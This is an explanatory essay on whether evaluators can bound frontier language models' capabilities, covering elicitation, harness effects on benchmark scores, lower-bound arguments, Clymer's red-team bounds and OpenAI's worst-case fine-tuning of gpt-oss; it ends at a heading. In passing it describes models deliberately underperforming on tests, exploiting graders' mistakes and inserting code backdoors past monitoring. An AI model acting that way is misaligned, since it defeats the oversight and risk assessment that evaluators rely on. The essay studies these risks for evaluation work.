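# Can Frontier Language Models, or Anyone Testing Them, Know the Full Extent of What They Can Learn?

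## What it means to know what a model can learn

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it a small piece at a time. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Companies, governments and researchers test them to find out what they can do, such as pass a bar exam, write software or help somebody design a toxic molecule. A test measures how one model performs on one set of tasks, but people usually want to know what the model could do with better instructions or tools, and what it could learn to do with more training.

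Researchers disagree about whether anyone can know the limits of what a model can learn. Some think tests can show that a model reaches a certain level, but never that it can go no higher. Others think evaluators can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities if they state the conditions under which it holds. There is also evidence that models have some usable knowledge of their own capabilities, so it may be possible to ask them. Researchers can easily misunderstand one another in this debate because "can", "learn" and "know" each have several meanings.

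### Training, prompting and the software around a model

A language model is, at its core, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Pretraining sets the parameters: a program goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments that raise the scores of the tokens that actually came next. Nobody specifies in advance which skills the model should learn. It learns grammar, arithmetic and a fair amount of chemistry because they help with prediction, and the developer finds out about them afterwards.

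Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples or rewards, which changes the model's parameters. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and anyone with the right access can use it to specialise a model. A prompt is the text that the model receives before it answers. It does not change the parameters, though its wording can change the result a good deal. If the prompt contains worked examples or a page of a manual, the model often does better at the task, which researchers call in-context learning. The improvement lasts only as long as the material stays in the prompt.

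A model also runs inside a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Even a bare chat window needs supporting software because, as Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a model cannot answer until something splits the user's text into tokens and picks output tokens from the scores. Commercial products add hidden instructions and content filters. Harding and Sharadin count all of this among the background conditions of a test and identify the model with the core function alone. So a claim about what a model can do is incomplete without a description of the set-up.

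### What a model has shown, what is latent and what it could learn

Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a model can prove theorems in a proof language that only a few hundred people use. A proof language is a formal notation that lets a program, called the checker, verify every step of an argument. She gives the model a hundred theorems with a plain request to prove them, and the checker accepts eleven of the proofs, so the model has shown that it can prove those eleven theorems.

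She then asks it to plan each proof in ordinary mathematics first, feeds the checker's error messages back to it and allows twenty attempts per theorem. The checker now accepts fifty-eight. The model's parameters haven't changed and nobody has taught it anything about the language, so the extra proofs reflect a latent capability, one that the model already has but does not show until somebody prompts, equips or lightly trains it in the right way. Her work to get the best performance out of the model is called elicitation.

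Some of the remaining theorems need a construct added to the language after the model's training data ended. Rewording the request won't help with those, but the model might prove them with the new chapter of the manual in its prompt, or after fine-tuning on fifty thousand recent proofs. If so, the capability is learnable, meaning the model lacks it now but could acquire it from some feasible amount of data, training or context.

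The border between latent and learnable capabilities is less clear than the example suggests. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (intervening on a model's internal activity) can bring it out, and as absent if it requires explicit training. Harding and Sharadin are more lenient. If very little fine-tuning, compared with the original training, is enough to produce a skill, they take that as indirect evidence that the earlier model already had it. The distinction matters in practice because, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with little data and computing power, while having to teach the model a capability is a higher and more predictable barrier. Yet a model can start from the same score, say zero theorems out of a hundred,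 in either case, and measuring the difference is itself a research problem.

Here, a capability is something a model would reliably succeed at under stated conditions, so a single failure does not rule one out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good golfer who misses an easy putt can still putt. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed test item similarly, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether a single success shows an ability. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that ability does not require control, so a small child who throws wildly and hits the bullseye was, on that throw, able to hit it. People who test models mostly want more than a single success, although for some harmful outputs even one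 may be a concern.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) puts the matter in terms of probability. Fix a computing budget, and let P be the probability that the model solves a given task within it. Above some threshold the task counts as within the model's capability, and below a vanishingly small value success is practically impossible. In between lie the tasks on which results vary a great deal. The budget does much of the work. Take a theorem that the model proves once in a thousand independent attempts. In a chat window that is a curiosity. With a harness that makes 3,000 attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The parameters have not changed at all. (The trick depends on the checker. A persuasive essay has no such program to pick the one good draft out of 3,000.)

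### What "trying" means for a model

A model may fail at a task because it cannot do it, or because its output was not an attempt, as when it refuses. Harding and Sharadin distinguish these cases in their definition, the conditional analysis of model abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which, reliably across the relevant tasks, the model's output succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is an attempt at X.

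The definition puts "tried" in quotation marks because it makes no claim about intentions. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test: an output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when somebody alters the input in ways that bear on X, and stays the same under other alterations. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the question were 24 plus 34, so the model was not adding. In the proof language, a model that has memorised a textbook proof will tend to reproduce it even after somebody changes a hypothesis of the theorem. A model that is constructing proofs will give a different proof when the hypothesis changes, but not when "prove" is replaced with "show that".

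The test's inventors admit that it has gaps. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. Behaviour also never fully settles which explanation is best, so an evaluator may have to look at the computation inside the model.

Conditional analyses of ability, which hold that someone can do something if they would succeed if they tried, are much older than language models, and so is the standard objection to them. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to red candy. He would succeed in taking a piece if he tried, but his aversion makes him unable to try, so he seems unable to take one. Harding and Sharadin consider a similar case for models, in which fine-tuning is so thorough that a model never attempts hate speech, whatever the prompt. Perhaps the model would succeed if it tried, but it is still tempting to say that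 the training has removed the ability.

One reply, from Mandelkern and two co-authors in 2017, is that a person can do X if there is some "practically available" action such that she would do X if she tried it. Reaching for the candy is not available to the man with the aversion. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, thinks this is circular, because these theories treat trying as just acting under another description, so asking whether someone can try is asking the original question again.

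The complaint seems serious for people but is milder for models, because Harding and Sharadin can replace the mysterious notion with a number. On their account, an action is available to a text-only model to the extent that the model assigns probability to strings of text that would carry it out. That probability depends on the prompt and the parameters, and a little fine-tuning may raise it from almost zero to almost one. Whether the perfectly reticent model "can" write hate speech therefore depends on whether the stated conditions allow fine-tuning.

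### Who could know, and from what

The possible knowers are the model itself, its developer and an outside evaluator. They have very different evidence.

The model has its prompt and whatever it computes from it. It cannot consult a list of its parameters or a log of its training. However, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises research in which models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct, and these estimates improved with scale.

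A developer has the model's parameters, its training data and saved copies from earlier stages of training. It can check whether a test theorem was in the data, fine-tune the model at will and read its hidden states, the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) fitted simple linear classifiers to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, to predict which capabilities a user's query called for. On 920 test queries, the classifiers got all three parts of the label right 94% of the time, before the model had produced any response. These classifiers identify what a task requires, but they don't measure whether the model can do it.

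An outside evaluator often sees only inputs and outputs, through an interface the developer controls. Harding and Sharadin argue that the unknown software around commercial models seriously hinders evaluation, since a failure may come from a filter or a hidden instruction rather than the model. Some evaluators negotiate deeper access, up to fine-tuning. Outside evaluators' main advantage over the developer is their independence.

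Knowing something takes more than having evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional account, in which knowledge is a belief that is true and justified. The justification requirement is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but most philosophers now think the account is still too weak. For example, an evaluator might test a model on a hundred hard theorems, see the checker reject every proof, and conclude that the model cannot prove them. She doesn't realize that the checker is misconfigured and rejects everything. If the model really cannot prove the theorems, her belief is true and she has decent grounds for it, but she is right by luck.

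Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge also requires sensitivity, meaning that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false. Philosophers dispute this condition, and no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, but it suits claims about models fairly well. To apply it here, we ask whether the test would have shown that the model could prove those theorems if it had been able to. With the broken checker, it would not have. A test may also miss an ability for subtler reasons, so failing it does not by itself prove inability.

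Reliabilism is useful for judging whether a model itself knows what it can learn. It holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Researchers can therefore measure how often the model's estimates of its own success turn out right, without deciding whether it has beliefs in any rich sense.

### Why the full extent is so much to ask

A model can learn a task with a given set of resources, including data, computing power, tools and time, if some procedure within those resources would bring it to reliable success on the task. Knowing the full extent of what a model can learn means knowing, for every task and every set of resources, whether the model can learn that task with those resources.

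The tasks alone make this daunting, because they include theorems nobody has stated, proof languages nobody has designed, and kinds of work nobody has thought of testing. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes a model's capabilities as a geometric shape. Better elicitation shows observers more of the shape. Each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures how far the shape extends in one direction, so a task nobody has thought of may lie in an unmeasured direction.

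As the resources r grow, L can only switch from 0 to 1, because a developer can leave the extra resources unused. A finding that a model cannot learn something therefore applies only up to a given r, and a larger r may overturn it. Removing the limit on r does not help, because with unlimited training a developer could overwrite every parameter. The answer would then describe the model's architecture and the training methods available at the time, rather than this particular model. Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a new model in any case, and that it differs only in degree from training afresh with the old parameters as a starting point. On their account, asking what a model can learn means asking which other models can be reached from it.

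Even a complete training recipe may not determine whether a model learns a task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed at it entirely, depending on the random numbers that set their initial parameters. Larger models were more likely to succeed. In the paper's own experiments, with ten random starts at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, skills appeared abruptly and at random moments in training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task. These models are tiny by frontier standards, and the randomness was observed in pretraining from scratch, so it is a guess that fine-tuning a frontier model works the same way. If it does, L should be a probability rather than 0 or 1, and a single failed run would not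 show that the recipe always fails.

Some claims about what a model can learn are much narrower. One example is "Nobody with fewer than ten thousand example proofs and a week of computing on one machine can get this model to prove theorems of this class", which specifies the task, the people and the budget. This claim may be false or hard to establish, but establishing it does not require judging tasks that nobody has imagined.

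## The view that tests cannot show a model's upper limit

Even when it covers only one task and one budget, a claim about a model's upper limit is a negative claim, because it means that nobody with those resources can get the model to do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests are bad at supporting negative claims. They write that a model's success at a task "conclusively establishes" that it has the capability. When the model fails, the evaluator may simply not have found the method that works. Tests therefore give lower bounds on what a model can do and never upper bounds. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, but the view has spread well beyond it. In October 2026, Mahran (2026) called it "a commonplace of AI evaluation"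 in *What Lies Beyond Perception*.

The asymmetry follows from how Harding and Sharadin define a capability. On their definition, a model can do X if some set of background conditions would make it succeed reliably. An evaluator can therefore show that a model can do X by finding one such set. To show that it cannot, she would have to rule out every set, including those with prompts nobody has written and tools nobody has built.

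She could accept that if she knew when to stop looking. Barnett and Thiergart's main premise is that she cannot know, because there are "no principled methods" for telling whether an evaluator has got the best out of a model. For example, the mathematician's checker accepted 58 proofs out of a hundred after she improved the harness, but she cannot tell from her results whether the next improvement would bring the total to 60 or to 90.

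The claim that success shows ability needs some qualification, since a model can pass a test without having the skill. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, read the logs of models working on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark that asks a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results. They found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer sitting in a file that came with the code. So a lower bound on a model's ability also assumes that the test measures what it is supposed to. An evaluator can check a suspicious success by reading the log, but can't check a failure the same way, because its log doesn't contain the method that would have worked.

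### What a failed test can miss

Barnett and Thiergart give several reasons why a model might later succeed at a task it has failed. The most obvious is that people keep improving the set-up through better prompts, new tools, further training and new ways of interacting with the model. These improvements involve both latent and learnable capabilities. An upper bound, as Barnett and Thiergart use the term, has to cover both, so it is harder to establish than a bound on the current model.

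In-context learning is another reason tests may not show a model's upper limit. A dangerous task may need several component skills, and a model that has only some of them might learn the rest from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every component could look safe and still be close to succeeding. For example, if a task has five steps and the model independently gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the task about 8% of the time. If a few pages of instructions raise its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the task about 59% of the time.

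Evaluators may also not think to test the relevant capability. A language model that has also trained on genomic data, to use Barnett and Thiergart's example, might notice biological threats that no human has considered. Even when evaluators have the right danger in mind, they usually test a proxy task that stands in for the real one. A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), points out that failing the proxy shows inability only if doing the real task requires being able to do the proxy. Our mathematician might quiz a model on the names of standard lemmas, assuming that anyone who can write long proofs must know them. A model that looks lemmas up with a search tool would fail the quiz but still write the proofs.

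### The same model in different set-ups

Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from cybersecurity. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tasks on buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, exploited 5% of these flaws in Meta's tests. With a new harness from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

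The Naptime report, by the Google security researchers Glazunov and Brand (2024), supports this with one correction. It gives average scores of 0.05, 0.71 and, with ten attempts, 1.00. The benchmark awards partial credit, so 0.05 is not quite the share of flaws that the model exploited. When the researchers reran the original prompt as a check, it scored 0.02 with one attempt and 0.20 with twenty, so extra attempts alone explain little of the jump.

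A less famous result from the same report supports the argument even better. In the new harness Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored only 0.26 with twenty attempts. Then Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt that spelled out the goal, and the score rose as high as 0.72. An evaluator who had stopped at 0.26, having already built a much better harness than the original, would have had every reason to blame the model. (Glazunov and Brand warn that these isolated puzzles are a long way from real security research, so the high scores have their own limits as evidence.)

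These models are old, but gaps as large have appeared with frontier models in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. These were the best results from each harness, and they used different reasoning effort settings. With effort set to "low" in both, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Spending does not explain the gap, since the 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000.

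In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an interest in better scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra also suggest that scores depend on the harness.

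ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. So 62.7% is a good measurement, though it would have been a bad estimate of Astra's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage mixed the two kinds of score, comparing Astra's 99.9% with a 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol that came from the standard harness.

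Sometimes part of the gap comes from the test. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the CORE-Bench team's own harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Correcting grading errors and removing one impossible task raised the 78% to 95%. When Nadgir and colleagues later ran the model on a repaired 39-task version of the benchmark, it scored 82.1% in the team's harness and 89.7% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance. Chance doesn't explain the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 51.3% on the same version in the team's harness and 94.9% in OpenAI's own. The developer's harness isn't always better, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in the team's harness and 92.3% of them in Claude Code.

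Cases like these are published because they are surprising, so they are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at public submissions to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Among models submitted with more than one harness, the median spread between a model's highest and lowest scores was 15.6 percentage points. Some of that is noise, since repeat submissions of the same model with the same harness had a median spread of 5.4 points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) held the model and tasks fixed and found that changing the harness changed accuracy by up to 28 points.

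How much the harness matters also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different harnesses. The agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, with wide margins of error. More reasoning effort does not reliably help, either. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that it gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the most expensive set-up she tried was the best.

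These spreads are large compared with the differences between rival models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on a harder coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when all used the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5's score changed by 9.5 points between two harnesses. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that omits how the evaluator elicited the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". To address the same problem, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions.

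(Some researchers use "upper bound" in another way. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) applies it to the best performance a model can reach in favourable conditions, for instance with a person helping it past technical obstacles. A result of that kind is still a lower bound on what the model can do.)

### Whether a failure is evidence of inability

All of this shows that failures can mislead, but not that they are worthless as evidence. Nobody can prove a universal negative by sampling in any empirical field, but people still learn a good deal from looking for something and not finding it. Barnett and Thiergart make the stronger claim that a failure "does not on its own provide strong evidence" of inability, which their argument does not support.

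Whether that is right depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability, and let s be the probability that the tests would reveal it if it did. If the model fails, and the tests never credit a model with a capability it lacks, the probability that it has the capability falls to

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If p is 0.5, failure in a weak search (s = 0.2) lowers the probability that the model has the capability only to 0.44, while failure in a strong search (s = 0.9) lowers it to 0.09. The probability reaches zero only when s is exactly 1. For any s between 0 and 1, failure is evidence that the capability is absent, but not proof. In effect, s is a graded form of Nozick's sensitivity condition.

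The most serious version of Barnett and Thiergart's complaint is that evaluators don't know s. Meta's original prompt evidently had a low s for GPT-4 Turbo, and nobody could tell that from the failures alone. Repeating the test in the same set-up doesn't fix this, because the failures may share one cause. Twenty attempts with the original prompt scored 0.20, while a single attempt in the new harness scored 0.71. Ten failures in ten very different set-ups would be better evidence of inability than a thousand in one set-up.

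But researchers can try to estimate s, for example by planting a capability in a model and seeing whether testers who haven't been told how to elicit it can find it. If s turned out to be high for some class of tasks, failures on those tasks would be strong evidence that the model can't do them. Barnett and Thiergart call the limitation fundamental and say that more thorough evaluation cannot overcome it. They seem right that testing cannot prove a model lacks a capability, but their claim extends to evidence only if nobody can get a decent estimate of s.

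### Why misuse is a partial exception

Barnett and Thiergart allow that tests could, in principle, assess the risk of humans misusing an existing model. An evaluator worried about misuse needs to find only what attackers could get the model to do, rather than everything it can do, which would be impossible. If her team is better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous capabilities and still cannot make the model help with an attack, then attackers presumably can't either. The tests would then set an upper limit on what those particular attackers could get the model to do.

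This works only if evaluators have an advantage over attackers. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators versions of the model without safety training, and permission to fine-tune, while the public gets only a monitored interface. The advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the model's parameters, and it may not exist at all against a state with large resources and secret expertise. Evaluators would also have to think of every route to harm that attackers might find. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart considered it "extremely likely" that evaluations were missing important routes or failing to get models' best performance.

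They do not extend the exception to a model that causes harm on its own initiative. In that case, evaluators have no human attacker to outdo, and the model might use abilities they did not discover or deliberately do badly on their tests. Fine-tuning might force it to show what it can do, but only on tasks for which humans can supply training examples.

A capable model acting alone can improve its own set-up, even when its operator fixes its tools, its computing budget and its access to the outside world. When ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, where it could execute code, the model wrote its own tools for each game, including planners, search algorithms and, in longer runs, small software libraries. An evaluator could try to bound what a model can do within its operator's limits, much as she would for a human attacker, but she would have to allow for every tool the model could build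 with what it has.

### Whether inspecting a model's internals avoids the problem

Barnett and Thiergart restrict their claim to evaluations that measure capabilities "based on observed behavior". An evaluator with access to a model's hidden states might hope that the claim does not apply to her. If she suspects that the model cannot tell valid proofs from subtly invalid ones, for example, she can run both kinds through it and test whether a probe, a small program that reads the hidden states, can separate the two.

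If the probe separates them, the model's states must differ. If it doesn't, the states may be the same, or they may differ in a way that the probe cannot pick up, as when the difference has a complicated form and the probe looks only for simple ones. Mahran puts the general point precisely: a probe can show that a distinction is absent only where it loses nothing of the representation it reads. With ordinary probes, then, the evaluator faces the same asymmetry as before. (Mahran also offers a formal proof that behavioural tests cannot establish such an absence without the model's cooperation.)

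Examining hidden states could still establish an upper limit, which behavioural tests cannot do. If the complete hidden states for two inputs were identical, the model could not use them to tell the inputs apart, so it would get at least one wrong on any task where the two need different answers. This limit would hold only for those inputs and the current parameters, because a hint in the prompt changes the input and fine-tuning changes the parameters.

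Evaluators will rarely find such a clear case. Most language models can repeat a short text word for word, so their internal states must differ for almost any two short texts, including a valid proof and an invalid one. The evaluator would need to show that the model cannot use this difference to judge validity, which requires understanding the model's computation far better than a probe allows.

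## The view that limits can be bounded under stated conditions

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether certain people could use it to do a certain kind of harm within a certain period, not everything it could ever do. Lower bounds on the model's capabilities answer only part of that question. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, her safeguards must at least cover the capabilities that testers have already seen, but she can't tell from the tests how much more they need to cover. She needs an upper bound, even a rough one, to decide that.

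In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a January 2025 post for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Josh Clymer describes how an evaluator might get an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests never give upper bounds, whereas Clymer defines a capability evaluation as producing a number that particular models' scores on a chosen measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment. The two positions are closer than they sound, because limiting the bound to particular models in a particular deployment excludes most of what Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can test.

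### From a test score to a bound on harm

Clymer's procedure has four steps. He illustrates them with a company that uses a model to write code and worries that the model might insert backdoors, hidden flaws that let somebody get past the code's security. The company first chooses a risk measure, such as the number of backdoors the model inserts in a month. It then builds a proxy task, a set of programming problems on which the model is supposed to try to insert a backdoor despite monitoring. In the third step, elicitation, a red team of people who play the attacker prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks. Finally, the company extrapolates from the results to a cautious estimate of how many backdoors the model might insert in a month of real work.

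Suppose the model gets a backdoor past the monitoring in 2 of 400 test problems, and the company gives it 10,000 programming jobs a month. If the model tried every time, the company should expect about 50 backdoors to get through. Because this estimate rests on only two successes, the true rate could easily be three times as high, so a cautious company would plan for 150. That margin accounts for the small number of successes, but not for the possibility that real jobs offer easier openings than the test problems did, and the error from that could be much larger.

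The choice of proxy therefore matters as much as the elicitation. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators might be able to justify a proxy when the danger is human misuse, as long as the evaluators understand the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how to justify one for a model acting on its own, since it might take a route no human would think of.

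### What people could get from a model, and what inputs could unlock

To bound what human attackers could get from a model, Clymer relies on the argument that Barnett and Thiergart accept for misuse, which uses a red team at least as dangerous as the people it stands in for. His example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists trying to misuse the model and are probably more skilled. The contractors can also read the same published research as the terrorists.

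Comparing a red team's labour and skill with those of attackers is sensible, but it may overrate the team. Users have repeatedly got around the safeguards of new models within days of release, although the developers' own testers had looked for ways to do so. A large crowd of users tries many odd ideas, and only one has to work. The comparison is more convincing when the attackers are few and the task needs long, skilled work, because a lucky idea is then less likely to be enough.

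Elicitation can also bound what the model might do when something in its ordinary work triggers behaviour that never appeared in testing. A coding model used at a thousand companies will process documents and instructions unlike any its testers tried. There is no attacker to imitate in this case, so the developer instead tests a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one plausibly could, such as a copy fine-tuned to do the dangerous task as well as possible. If that copy can't do serious damage in the planned deployment, the original shouldn't be able to either. Clymer thinks this kind of bound is harder to justify because it depends on how well fine-tuning works.

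### Why the deployment has to stay fixed

Both kinds of bound assume a stationary deployment, in which the model and its environment don't change. If somebody publishes a better harness, attackers will be stronger than the ones last year's red team represented. If the operator gives the model new tools, it will meet inputs that the earlier tests did not cover. Clymer doubts that a developer could ever find a substitute for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose future inventions could make a published model much more dangerous.

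He suggests forecasting such improvements or monitoring them. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can treat a long deployment as a series of short, fixed ones. At the start of each period, it reruns the tests with the latest methods, and if the results are bad, it can restrict or withdraw the model. The bound then has to hold only until the next round of tests. This answers much of Barnett and Thiergart's worry about later improvements in prompts and tools, though it stops working if someone steals the model's parameters.

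### What fine-tuning has to achieve

Testers often start with a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. That removes most refusals, but the model may still fall short in subtler ways. Because it learned from human text, it may respond to an unusual task roughly as a person would instead of working out the best method available to it. A stronger approach is to fine-tune the model on tasks like the dangerous one and then test it on tasks it hasn't seen.

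Clymer breaks the case for fine-tuning into assumptions that a developer would have to defend. One is that the training tasks resemble the test tasks closely enough that a model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform in training. Splitting the tasks at random reliably ensures this only when there are many of them. If a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, the most important task may land in the test set with nothing like it in the training set. The model may then do badly on that task for reasons that the training did not address.

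Developers sometimes deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks. If they trained on tasks very close to the test, they might teach the model a new skill and mistake it for one the model already had. For an upper bound, overestimating the model's abilities in this way is safer than underestimating them, but it can still lead a developer to hold back a harmless model.

The training signal must also penalize underperformance, and this assumption is the most likely to fail as models improve. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can only push a model towards what the human demonstrators can do. If human graders score the outputs instead, a better answer earns no extra reward unless they can recognize it as better. A model much more capable than its graders might learn to exploit their mistakes.

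Human graders can compensate by spending a week on something the model produced in five minutes, so Clymer thinks the general problem may arise only once models are highly superhuman. But a model can be better than people at one thing and worse at most others. He imagines one that recognizes the owner of an anonymous account from the style and content of the posts, which a hurried tester would probably miss. Models also work differently from people. In RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training such an agent to copy human working habits might make it perform worse.

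Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, can find strategies that nobody demonstrated. How much this helps depends on the task. It helps our mathematician because her checker accepts any valid proof, including one that no human would have written. Someone who wants to know how persuasive a model could become has no such checker. Even with perfect grading, the best strategy may be so rare that the model never tries it.

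The last assumption is that training actually removes the underperformance it penalizes. Clymer gives a good reason to expect this in simple cases. Refusing is a simple habit, and a few examples are usually enough to get rid of it. Other cases are harder:

- Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them.
- A shortfall on rare tasks has little effect on training. If a model fails on one task in a thousand, fixing that task can raise its average score by at most 0.1 points out of 100. That hardly matters for most purposes, but it does if success on any single task would be dangerous.
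- Some future models might learn on the job for a month at a time. Developers may have no effective way to train over such long stretches, so they could not use training to find out how good the model is at it.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which would make every one of these assumptions harder to defend.

Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Researchers can investigate it with models whose skills they have deliberately hidden. A developer who adds a safety margin to the result can also tolerate some underperformance. So the bound is only as reliable as the evidence for its assumptions, and that evidence will be much better for some tasks than for others.

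### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, so anyone can download its parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads of the model a month from a single site. A developer can't recall downloaded copies or monitor their use, so it has to do its most important testing before release.

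For that reason, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, acted as the attacker, or the red team in Clymer's terms, and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but can't train a model of this quality from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, reasoning that few attackers would have better ones.

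The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High", the level on its risk scale at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The argument has the form

fine-tuned gpt-oss ≤ o3 < High.

The results roughly fit the left-hand part. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though some of its training had targeted that weakness. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack unless they were given hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might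 add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models, but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release the model.

The biology result is the stronger evidence. Training raised the scores considerably, so the team was clearly doing something an attacker would want to do, but the model still ended up near o3. Having many copies of the model vote on each answer didn't raise the scores further. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in the model's pretraining, and an attacker might hope to gain by putting it back. The team didn't try this, but it found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that reduction. This suggests that restoring the data wouldn't bring a quick gain, though Wallace and colleagues don't rule it out.

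The cybersecurity result is less reassuring as a bound. Fine-tuning hardly helped, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses rather than ignorance of security. For example, the model misjudged how long its tools would run and gave up on promising approaches too soon. A better harness can sometimes fix such failures. In Google's Project Naptime tests, adding one sentence to the prompt nearly tripled a model's score. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple harnesses and list this among the reasons they may not have elicited the model's best performance.

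The argument's claim that o3 is below High rests on OpenAI's own judgement. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the study's methods and found that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for what counts as High. If o3 were more capable than OpenAI thought, gpt-oss would still be no better than o3, but that comparison would be less reassuring.

METR's review was limited because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI said it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that these included five of the six most urgent. One of the five was to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to inability. Without that separation, evaluators could have learned little from a low score about what the model can do.

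### What the OpenAI result bounds, for whom and until when

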